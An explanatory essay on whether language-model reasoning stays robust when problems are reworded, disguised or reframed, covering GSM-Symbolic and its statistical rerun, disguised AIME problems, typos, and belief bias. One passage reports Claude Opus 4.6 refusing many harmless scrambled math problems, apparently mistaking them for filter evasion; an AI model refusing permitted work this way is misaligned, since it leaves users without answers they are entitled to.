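# Whether language model reasoning holds up when the context changes, and how feedback corrects errors in models and people

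## What robust reasoning is, and the argument about feedback

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People now use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for mathematics, programming and other work that takes several steps. Researchers call a model's reasoning robust when its answer depends only on the parts of a problem that matter. One common explanation for why models fall short of this is that they lack the continual feedback from the world that corrects people's mistakes.

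Primary-school arithmetic is enough to show what the standard requires. The original problem in this table is much like those in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022), and each of the other versions changes one thing.

| Version | Problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mark has 12 trees in his yard. He plants 13 more. How many trees does he have now? | 25 |
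| New name | Amina has 12 trees in her yard. She plants 13 more. How many trees does she have now? | 25 |
| Irrelevant sentence | Mark has 12 trees in his yard. His neighbor cut down 5 trees last year. Mark plants 13 more. How many trees does he have now? | 25 |
| Changed condition | Mark has 12 trees in his yard. He plants 13 more and then cuts down 5. How many trees does he have now? | 20 |

Two of these versions mention cutting down 5 trees. To get both right, a solver has to keep track of whose trees they were.

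### How a model produces an answer

The program first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A neural network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It may always pick the most probable token, or it may draw one at random according to the probabilities. Random draws are why the same question can get different answers. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes this process as a function that computes p(t | x), the probability of each possible next token t given a context x.

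The context is all the text the model receives when it answers: instructions, question, documents and earlier conversation. The model adds its own words to the context as it writes, so its output becomes part of its input (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, *Predictive Minds*, 2023). If a model writes that 12 + 13 = 26, it bases everything it writes afterwards on text that contains the mistake.

Training sets the network's parameters, the very large set of adjustable numbers that its behavior depends on. In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts each next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, explain that the training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and sends the error back through the network to adjust the parameters. This favors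 likely text, but nothing in the procedure separately requires the network to give the same answer to two wordings of one problem. Højer argues that this consistency appears only to the extent that regularities in the training text happen to produce it. For example, "Amina" is a different input from "Mark", so a model must have learned that the name makes no difference to the sum.

A model may also have seen the original problem before. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, warns that a network can memorize its training examples and answer them all perfectly, with no guarantee that it will work on new ones. That is a good reason to alter a familiar problem before drawing conclusions from a model's success on it.

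A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. For the changed condition, a model might write "Mark starts with 12 trees; 12 + 13 = 25; he cuts down 5; 25 − 5 = 20." Each step becomes part of the context, so the model predicts the answer from text that already contains the 25 and the subtraction, instead of getting from the question to 20 in one prediction. In the early 2020s, users got such steps mainly by prompting for them.

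A reasoning model writes reasoning tokens unprompted because its developers have trained it to. By Højer's account, developers typically start with many example solutions and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. OpenAI tells developers that the extra tokens help a model plan, use tools and inspect alternatives. The company hides these tokens in its programming interface, but according to its *Reasoning models* guide they still take up room in the context. The programmer Armin Ronacher notes that they "really are just text", which the model writes to a scratchpad before its answer.

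Researchers disagree about whether what language models do counts as reasoning. Højer prefers to call it inference, because predicting likely tokens doesn't guarantee logical consistency. Kulveit and colleagues expect more from prediction, because language reflects the world and a system that predicts language well should therefore learn to model much of the world. Researchers can measure robustness without settling this dispute by changing a problem and checking what happens to the answer.

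### Invariance and sensitivity

Robust reasoning has two requirements. In what follows, x is a problem, T is a change to it, a(x) is the correct answer and m(x) is the model's answer.

- Invariance: if a(T(x)) = a(x), then m(T(x)) should equal m(x).
- Sensitivity: if a(T(x)) ≠ a(x), then m(T(x)) should equal a(T(x)).

Amina's name and the neighbor's trees test invariance. Mark's own felled trees test sensitivity.

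Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted both kinds of check from software testing. Their invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the prediction, and their directional expectation tests change it in a way that should shift the prediction in a specified direction. These tests are useful partly because a tester can compare two answers without knowing the right one. But this also means that a model that wrongly answers 24 to the first three versions of the tree problem counts as invariant. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) avoid this problem in *One Word, Different Action*, which tests models that choose actions for a robot. They count a pair of decisions as invariant only if both are correct and identical, and as sensitive only if both are correct and differ as the new instruction requires.

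Højer proposes a finer-grained definition of invariance that compares probabilities instead of answers. For every change that preserves the logic of a problem, the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change should stay below some small number ε. This condition can be too strict. If the name in a problem changes from Mark to Amina, a good model should make the word "Amina" more probable, and only the probability of 25 needs to stay the same.

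Stolfo and colleagues find a neat way to pull the two demands apart, using the numbers in the problem. Replace 12 and 13 with 10 and 15, and the total is still 25. Replace them with 30 and 41, and it becomes 71. Let P be the model's probabilities over possible answers before a swap, P′ the probabilities after it, and δ(P, P′) a measure of the difference between them:

- The total effect of the numbers is the average of δ over all swaps.
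- The direct effect is the average of δ over only those swaps that keep the correct result the same.

A perfect solver has a direct effect of zero, because the direct effect measures how much the model's output changes when the numbers in a problem change but the correct answer stays the same. The simplest measure of change, δ, is 1 if the model's top answer changes and 0 if it does not. But the top answer can change from one wrong number to another, so Stolfo and colleagues add a second measure, which tracks how much probability the old correct answer loses and the new one gains.

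In all of these tests, someone has to decide which changes leave the answer the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is removed. This is easy to judge when only a name changes, but harder when a sentence is added. If the sentence about the neighbor had read "Five trees came down last year", a careful person might wonder whether the trees were Mark's, and a model's answer of 20 would have shown that the test was badly written.

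Some changes make a problem unanswerable. If the problem no longer gives the number of trees Mark started with, the right response is to point that out. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) treats this as a separate requirement of reliable reasoning, alongside invariance. It also fits under sensitivity, because the correct answer changes to "there is no way to tell."

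A program can easily meet one demand and fail the other. One that memorized the original problem and prints 25 whenever a question mentions planting trees would pass both invariance tests in the table and fail the sensitivity test. One that adds all the trees planted and subtracts all the trees cut down, whoever owned them, would get the changed condition right and the neighbor's version wrong. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about ethics, that a model giving generic answers to every dilemma would score as perfectly invariant without responding to the details of any of them. Real models can be uneven too. The four that Liu and colleagues tested were all better at keeping a correct decision than at revising one, whereas in the experiments of Stolfo and colleagues, larger models without instruction training were more sensitive than smaller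 ones but not reliably more invariant.

You can't judge either property by how well an answer reads. A model can write "Taking away the 5 felled trees leaves Mark with 20" in reply to both versions that mention felling, and the sentence is just as grammatical and confident when it is wrong. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is using language in the world and draws on reasoning and knowledge. In people the two depend on different brain systems, and some patients who have lost nearly all their language can still do arithmetic and play chess. Pretraining is very good at producing formal competence, but Mahowald and colleagues consider it a fallacy to infer good thinking from good language. Their list of what models do badly predates reasoning models, but the distinction does not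 depend on that list.

The fallacy is tempting because the inference usually works on people. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) observe that fluency tends to go with competence in ordinary conversation, so listeners treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. The same habit makes people more likely to believe a hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. A tidy chain of thought does not prove that the reasoning is sound either, because the steps a reader can follow are not always what produced the answer. Højer cites work in which models did better on certain tasks after writing steps that made no sense.

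### The argument about feedback

Several writers trace the failings of models to what happens, or fails to happen, after a model gives an answer. Put together, their case has four premises:

1. Model reasoning degrades when the context shifts.
2. Models lack feedback from the world.
3. Without feedback, errors stay uncorrected.
4. Human reasoning is reliable because feedback corrects it.

The argument about feedback is that models reason less robustly than people because they get no signal from outside the text when they are wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues come closest to making this argument in full. They describe human judgment as part of a loop in which "the world, other agents, and institutions continually push back", and they hold that a generative model has no point at which it could test or withdraw a claim.

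A model's reasoning degrades if it breaks one of the two demands more often when the context is unfamiliar. Its reasoning could degrade when distracting sentences are added to a problem but not when the names are changed. Richard Sutton, who developed many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, made a broader claim in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, finds a solution to the problems the network has seen, but that nothing in the procedure makes that solution work well on other problems.

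Sutton also states the premise about missing feedback most bluntly. In his view, a model in conversation never finds out what the right reply was, because nothing in its setup defines one. An animal, by contrast, predicts what will happen and then sees what happens. Patel objected that models trained to solve olympiad problems surely have the goal of getting them right. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because its consequences can be computed, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience. Kulveit and colleagues hold a milder version. They think models do act, though less directly than people, because people and software respond to what models write. The main difference they saw in 2023 was that models mostly could not yet perceive the effects of their actions, and they expected that gap to close. So the premise can refer to a model's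 training, to its work on a question, or to what it learns from its answers afterwards, and it might be true of one and false of another.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) offers an explanation for why errors would persist without feedback. It defines a world model as a system that maintains an explicit estimate of the state of its surroundings and predicts how that state will change. When a prediction doesn't match what the system observes, the mismatch exposes an error and can trigger a correction. Such a system can still be wrong, but it has more to check itself against than a model that generates text without an explicit state. The argument depends on how strictly we read the word "uncorrected". Someone who adds 12 and 13 and gets 26 may find the mistake by going over the sum again, without any outside information. If models can do the same, the premise holds only for errors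 that rereading cannot catch.

Kulveit and colleagues borrow from neuroscience the idea that human perception is "constrained hallucination", in which the brain constantly guesses and error signals from the senses correct its guesses. Benzon (2023), in *A quick remark on so-called “hallucinations” in LLMs and humans*, extends the idea to speech. In Benzon's view, people also make things up by default, and they anchor their talk in events that others can observe because they have to get along with other people. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) also credits human error correction to feedback loops, but adds self-doubt and metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Both happen inside a person's head, so they fit awkwardly into an argument about correction by the world. The comparison between people and models also has critics. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to Quattrociocchi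 and colleagues, accepts their warning about persuasive text but rejects the stage-by-stage matching of people with models on which they based it.

Each premise could be false on its own, with different consequences for the argument. If models received plenty of feedback and still failed on the example of the neighbor's trees, a shortage of feedback could not be the whole explanation. If people reasoned well where nothing ever corrected them, something else would have to explain the difference between people and models. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves list seven differences, including causal reasoning and the ability to withhold judgment, so even a reader who accepts that models fail where people succeed has several other possible causes to consider.

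## Changing the wording or numbers of a problem

A model that can solve the tree problem should also be able to solve it with a different name or different numbers. In the best-known test of this, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems, into templates. The tree problem would become "[name] has x trees in the yard and plants y more", with rules for choosing x and y so that the answer stays sensible. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Eight worked examples preceded every question.

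### What GSM-Symbolic reported

Most of the models did worse on the variants than on the 100 originals. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-2 from 53% to 41.4%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues split the 5,000 variants into 50 sets of 100, and scores also varied between sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart.

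GSM-Symbolic argued that the models were matching each question to similar ones in their training data and copying the steps. It hypothesized that language models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". It also relied on a separate experiment, in which adding irrelevant clauses to the problems lowered accuracy much more than changing the names and numbers did.

New names and numbers lowered scores mostly in small models. The strongest models' scores barely changed, even in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95% on the original problems and 94.9% on the variants, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, rose from 93% to 94.5%.

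### How much of the drop was chance

A score on 100 questions is less precise than it looks. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right. The standard error, which is the typical distance between its score on one test and its true ability, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

About one time in twenty, the model will score more than 6 points above or below 90% by chance. A fall from 90% to 86% is therefore weak evidence of a real decline.

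Chance alone could also explain the spread between sets. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were 12 points apart.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) used Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper as a case study in applying basic statistics to such tests. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared their 50 variant scores with the original score as if the original score were exact, though it also came from only 100 questions. In a later version, they accept that the drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who really understands a question gets every version of it right, so it makes no sense to model understanding as a 90% chance of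 success.

They have a point, but they claim more than it supports. A model that solves some variants of a problem and fails others does break the invariance requirement, whatever its average score. But that doesn't show that the model does better on the originals than on the variants, as one would expect if it had memorized the originals. It also doesn't show that the model can't reason, because people who understand addition sometimes make mistakes too.

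Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the experiment again with better statistics. They tested 20 of the original 25 models, all of them open-weight (anyone can download the parameters) and none larger than 27 billion parameters. Their main tool was a mixed-effects model, which in its simplest form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = bᵢ + β·V.

Here p is the probability that a language model answers correctly, bᵢ measures how easy template i is for it, and V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. β measures how much being a variant changes the odds of a correct answer, after accounting for how easy each template is. The equation includes bᵢ because 50 variants of one problem are not independent evidence, since a model that can't handle percentages may fail all 50 variants of a percentage problem. They refitted the equation 2,000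 times on random resamples of the templates to see how much β could vary by chance.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Running 20 such tests should produce about one false alarm, and after a standard correction for this, only Phi-2's drop in accuracy, from 60% to 39.7%, was still significant.

The results don't show that the other twelve models handle the variants as well as the originals. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7 points and still missed the threshold, because 100 original problems are too few to confirm a drop of that size. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, by about 5 points on average. That looks like a real pattern, but every model was tested on the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, all the scores would drop together.

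The original problems were probably easier. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained systematically larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured the arithmetic load of a problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all its whole numbers. For 12 and 13 trees this gives 1.08 + 1.11 = 2.19, and for 120 and 130 trees it gives 4.19. When they added this sum to their equation, the effect of using a variant was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

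They don't think arithmetic slips should count as reasoning errors. A model that fails when the numbers get bigger is still less robust than one that doesn't, but its weakness is specific and a calculator would fix it.

The eight models also failed in different ways. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the eight worked examples in four formats, two in ordinary language and two as Python code, and checked which formats eliminated the drop.

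| Model | Originals → variants | What removed the significant drop | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% → 39.7% | Writing code for a computer to run | Weak arithmetic with larger numbers |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0% → 12.0% | Listing the given quantities first, or writing code | Losing track of which number belongs to what |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0% → 61.1% | All four new formats | Patterns learned in training |
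| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% → 75.1% | All four new formats | Patterns learned in training |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55.0% → 47.4% | All four new formats | Trouble solving a problem and following an unfamiliar format at once |

The suggested causes are guesses based on the models' behavior, since nobody examined their internal workings. Changing the format of the worked examples affected Llama's accuracy far more than changing the names and numbers in the problem. When the examples used a different plain-language format, its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21%, and it often gave no answer.

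The rerun also shows that these results are hard to reproduce. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Gemma-7b lost about 24 points, one of the largest drops in their study, but Długosz and colleagues measured a loss of 0.3 points. The original paper lists the same variant score, 25.6%, for both the base version of Gemma-7b and the version trained to follow instructions, which looks like a copying error.

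### Disguised competition problems

Primary-school arithmetic is too easy to reveal much about current models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition. It disguises the text with 13 reversible transformations but leaves the numbers, logic and answers unchanged. Here is what some of these transformations would do to the first sentence of the tree problem.

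| Transformation | Result |
|---|---|
| Double negation | Mark has not not 12 trees in his yard. |
| Wrapper | Mark has 12 3(trees) in his yard. (A note explains that "3(trees)" means "trees".) |
| Word reversal | yard. his in trees 12 has Mark |
| Symbol reversal | kraM sah 21 seert ni sih .dray |
| Interleaving with another problem | Mark Sam has buys 12 3 trees pens in at his the yard. shop. |

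Other transformations lay the characters out in a grid, for example in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle. The prompt always explained the transformation, except for the double negation, which can be read without a key. For the scrambled text, the prompt included an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it.

Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best models, but by about half for some open-weight models (47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B). All the models handled double negations and wrappers fairly well. They did worse when the disguise broke words into separate characters, and on some of these tasks Qwen3-30B got nothing right. Even Gemini scored only 65% on the 2024 problems when the text snaked up and down the columns of a grid, compared with 99% when the same text snaked back and forth along the rows.

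Claude Opus 4.6 also lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to evade them with forbidden instructions. A refusal breaks the invariance requirement, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have done the mathematics, so an average that mixes refusals with wrong answers is a poor measure of reasoning.

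The open-weight scores have a similar problem. Each disguised question requires both decoding and mathematics, and the final score doesn't separate them. The benchmark also counts an answer as wrong if the model reaches a limit of 32,000 tokens. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved no problems, so at least some of its attempts may have reached the limit. The limit can't explain all the failures, because Qwen3-30B used only 13,000 tokens on average on the vertical grid and solved about 1% of the problems.

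To get around the decoding problem, Golikov and colleagues ran another test without disguising the problems. They put several unrelated AIME problems into one prompt, asked the model to solve all of them, and scored only the last one. Every open-weight model they tried, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when it had to solve others first. The commercial models held up better, though cost limited their test to a sequence of four problems. Most of the added context in this test is the model's own earlier reasoning.

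Golikov and colleagues think the earlier work distracts the model. They measured attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model predicts the next one. In three of the open-weight models, the middle and later layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the first three problems while the model worked on the fourth. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because some attention to old text may be harmless and nobody tested whether accuracy recovers without it.

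### Typos, and whether writing out the steps helps

Romanou and colleagues altered questions from several widely used tests by adding typos, stray spaces or extra punctuation, or by paraphrasing them. For each kind of change, they recorded the worst result, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Changes to individual words, such as typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points, while paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5's score fell by up to 9.3 points with word changes and 5.7 with paraphrases, although it was running with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer and easier.

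These losses are large enough that a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. In most of those models, about half of the variation between right and wrong answers came from answers to the same question changing when it was reworded, and the rest came from some questions being harder than others. That half is an upper limit because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the changes may have been random.

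Some errors came from copying altered text rather than from faulty reasoning. On a programming test, changes to individual words cut Qwen-32B's score from 37% to under 1%. When the prompt contained a word with a space in the middle, such as "numbe r", the model sometimes copied the space into its program, which then would not run even though its logic was correct.

A chain of thought might be expected to protect a model, since it gives the model a chance to restate a garbled question before answering it. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, using the most harmful changes to individual words:

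| | Clean question | Altered question | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With a chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Writing out the steps made the model more accurate, but it removed only about a seventh of the damage. To find out when it helps, the researchers had GPT-5 grade the quality of each chain of thought out of 100. Reasoning scored two or three points lower on the altered questions, and answers were more often correct when the reasoning scored higher. They conclude that a chain of thought protects accuracy mainly when the change to the question hasn't damaged the chain itself. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-5 could see the correct answer while grading. They told it to ignore whether the model had got the question right, but it may not have done so.

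### Predicting which correct answers will break

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, tried to predict which of a model's correct answers are fragile, as part of a competition. The organizers took competition-level mathematics problems that a model reliably solved and rewrote them in several ways. They called an answer robust if no kind of rewrite lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 points, and spurious if at least one kind lowered it by 25 points or more.

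Among the four smaller models, two models had labels for the same problem in 20 cases, and the labels agreed every time. This suggests that fragility depends more on the problem than on the model, so Ishraq and colleagues tried to predict it from the problem's difficulty. They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside a network as it processes a question, to estimate how long another model would need to reason about the problem. They predicted that the answer would be robust if the estimated time was short.

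The probe was right in 28 of 34 cases, compared with 24 for a guess based on the length of the problem's text and 18 for always making the same guess for a given model. But Ishraq and colleagues had noticed in those same 34 cases that easier problems were more robust. On 14 cases that the organizers kept hidden, the probe got 10 right and constant guessing got 9. On MATH, another collection of problems, the easier ones were more fragile. The probe is not yet reliable enough to flag fragile answers.

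On the olympiad problems, changes to the surface of the text seldom decided the label. More often, the deciding change was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the right response was to say there was no solution. This breakdown covers only seven problems, but it suggests that rewording is no longer the hardest test for models that can do olympiad mathematics.

### Why harmless changes do harm

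The simplest explanation is test contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the training data. GSM8K is public, and a model that had memorized its answers would do better on the originals than on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues found this pattern in 21 of 25 models. However, the larger numbers in the variants could produce the same pattern, so it is weaker evidence of contamination than it first seemed. The best remaining candidates for contamination are Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, because larger numbers do not seem to explain their losses. But those losses disappeared when the worked examples changed format, so they could also have come from sensitivity to the prompt.

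The disguised AIME problems don't settle the question either. They keep the original numbers and answers, so a model that decodes a problem and recognizes it can recall the answer. GPT-5.4's small losses show that it can decode the disguised problems, but not that it solved every one from scratch. Testing that would require new numbers or new problems.

Another explanation is the way text is split into tokens. A common word like "trees" may be a single token, while "seert" is probably split into several fragments that rarely appear together in the training data. Golikov and colleagues attribute the failures on scrambled characters to this splitting, which is consistent with the finding that disguises hurt performance less when they kept words whole. Long numbers may cause similar problems, since they often take more than one token. But scrambled text is also very rare in the training data,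 so we can't tell from these results whether the splitting or the rarity causes the failures.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, give the best evidence that rarity by itself affects accuracy. They argued that a system trained to predict text will tend to produce likely text, even on tasks with only one correct answer. They asked GPT-4 to reverse lists of words. It got 97% right when the correct answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% when the answer was an unlikely string of words. Both kinds of list kept the words whole, so unusual word fragments can't explain the gap.

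The reason is easiest to see in a formula. A system that predicts by probability should rank possible answers according to

p(answer | problem) ∝ p(problem | answer) × p(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the problem, and the second measures how common that answer is in general. If the system works out the problem perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer and the second has no effect. If the system is unsure, the second factor pulls it towards what people usually write. In one of their examples, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence by shifting every letter back 12 places in the alphabet. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but has little to do with the coded sentence.

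The task itself can also be rare. GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13 places, a version over 100 times more common on the internet. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. Both calculations use the same method, so a solver that had learned the method in general would do equally well on both.

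*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the GPT-4 tests on o1-preview, a newer model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step. It did almost equally well on the common and rare versions of most tasks, and did worse on the rare ones only when the researchers made the tasks harder. But on the decoding task it still got 92% right for the most likely sentences and 47% for the least likely. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the correct answer was an unlikely one. Reinforcement learning is a form of feedback, so this is some evidence that feedback during training makes models less dependent on familiar text. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from feedback, because o1-preview also wrote a long chain of thought before answering.

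## Changing a problem's content, rules or solution

The subject of a logic problem can make a large difference to how well both people and models solve it. Psychologists call this a content effect. People reason more accurately about familiar or believable situations than about abstract or unbelievable ones, even when the logic is the same.

### The same logic with different content

The best-known example is a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to check that every card with a D also has a 3?

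The answer is D and 7. The D card breaks the rule if it has anything but a 3 on the back, and the 7 breaks it if it has a D on the back. The 3 can't break the rule, because any letter may go with a 3. Most people correctly choose D but tend to choose 3 instead of 7. Fewer than 10% of participants pick the right pair, according to research cited in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026).

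Many more people solve the puzzle when it is about drinking. Each card stands for a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The correct answer is to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The logical form is the same, but the task may differ slightly, because in the bar you look for someone who is breaking a rule, whereas with letters and numbers you have to find out whether the rule is true.

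Content also affects how people judge syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Here is a valid one with an unbelievable conclusion:

> All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is false because the first premise is false. The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow, since plenty of things that need water are not flowers. People tend to accept arguments like the one about roses and sometimes reject arguments like the one about whales. Psychologists call this belief bias. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

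Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave problems of both kinds to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers. People and models were both strongly inclined to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Both also did better on Wason problems with realistic rules, although in two of the models this advantage was only marginally significant. People's overall score on the Wason problems was not significantly better than chance, and the models generally did better. On a much easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", content hardly affected the accuracy of either people or models.

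These results support the premise that model reasoning degrades when the context changes, because a content effect violates the invariance requirement. But people made the same kinds of mistake despite a lifetime of feedback from the world, which complicates the argument about feedback.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are long out of date, and the best recent models show almost no belief bias on simple syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 100% of the time when logic and believability agreed and 99.2% when they conflicted. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, fell from 82% to 35.2%.

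Part of Llama's gap probably comes from a tendency to call arguments invalid, rather than from belief bias. Most of the conclusions in this test were unbelievable or made of nonsense words. By Poddar and colleagues' counts, a program that called every argument invalid would score 78% where logic and believability agreed and 26% where they conflicted. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, recognizing only 16% of the valid arguments.

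Some reasoning models still make errors on Wason's puzzle. Abe and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on arbitrary rules and on rules about duties, such as a nurse's duty to wear gloves if there is blood. Every model did better on the rules about duties. Without worked examples, Qwen3-32B solved 98.8% of the problems about duties and 60% of the arbitrary ones, and gpt-oss-120b solved 100% and 70%.

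The wrong choices also follow a pattern. Wason thought that people look for cards that could confirm the rule, a form of confirmation bias. Later psychologists suggested matching bias, a habit of picking whatever the rule mentions. The two explanations can be tested by changing the rule so that a card with a D must *not* have a 3. The 3 is now one of the cards to check, so someone who always picks D and 3 gets the right answer by luck. On rules about duties, the smaller reasoning model gpt-oss-20b chose the correct second card 55% of the time when the rule contained no negation and 95% when its second half was negative. Of the two biases, only matching bias predicts this improvement. The larger reasoning models made almost no mistakes on these rules, with or without negation.

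### Why a believable conclusion can look valid

To find the cause of belief bias, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked inside the networks, in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They first needed a measure that would not mistake a habit of rejecting arguments for belief bias. If A is a model's accuracy on one kind of syllogism, their measure is

content effect = ½ [(A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable)) + (A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable))].

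A value of 0 means that believability makes no difference, and 1 means that the model judges by believability alone. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it recognized all the valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 61% of those with unbelievable ones. It rejected 98% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but only 67.5% of those with believable ones. Its content effect was therefore

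½ [(1.00 − 0.61) + (0.98 − 0.675)] ≈ 0.35.

Each layer of a language model represents the argument it is processing as a long list of numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged these lists over the arguments that the model labeled valid and subtracted the average over those it labeled invalid. The difference is a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way, using the model's answers about whether single statements were true.

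The directions for truth and validity were similar. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.53 and 0.64, while the validity direction had a similarity of at most 0.13 with the directions for two other judgments. When the researchers added the "true" direction to the numbers inside the network, the model began to call invalid arguments valid. This is good evidence that the networks partly mix up truth and validity, because adding the direction for one changed the model's judgments of the other. Models whose two directions were more alike also had larger content effects.

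A chain of thought removed most of the bias, cutting the content effect from 0.35 to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.21 to 0.01 in Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model. But the directions for truth and validity remained close together, so a network can represent the two similarly and still give the right answer.

Writing out the steps does not always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote seemingly logical analyses but then gave the verdict that matched what was believable. Prior beliefs can also interfere when a model has to revise a conclusion after new evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) found this bias in most of the models it tested, including GPT-5.1, but almost none in Qwen3-32B when that model reasoned at length first.

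### Equivalent descriptions of a choice

A problem can test invariance even if it has no right answer. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs for fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. They described the programs in two ways:

| Wording | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does |
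| Losses | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do |

Both rows describe the same outcomes, and an average of 200 people survive under every option. Yet people tend to choose the safe option when they read about gains and the gamble when they read about losses, which is called a framing effect.

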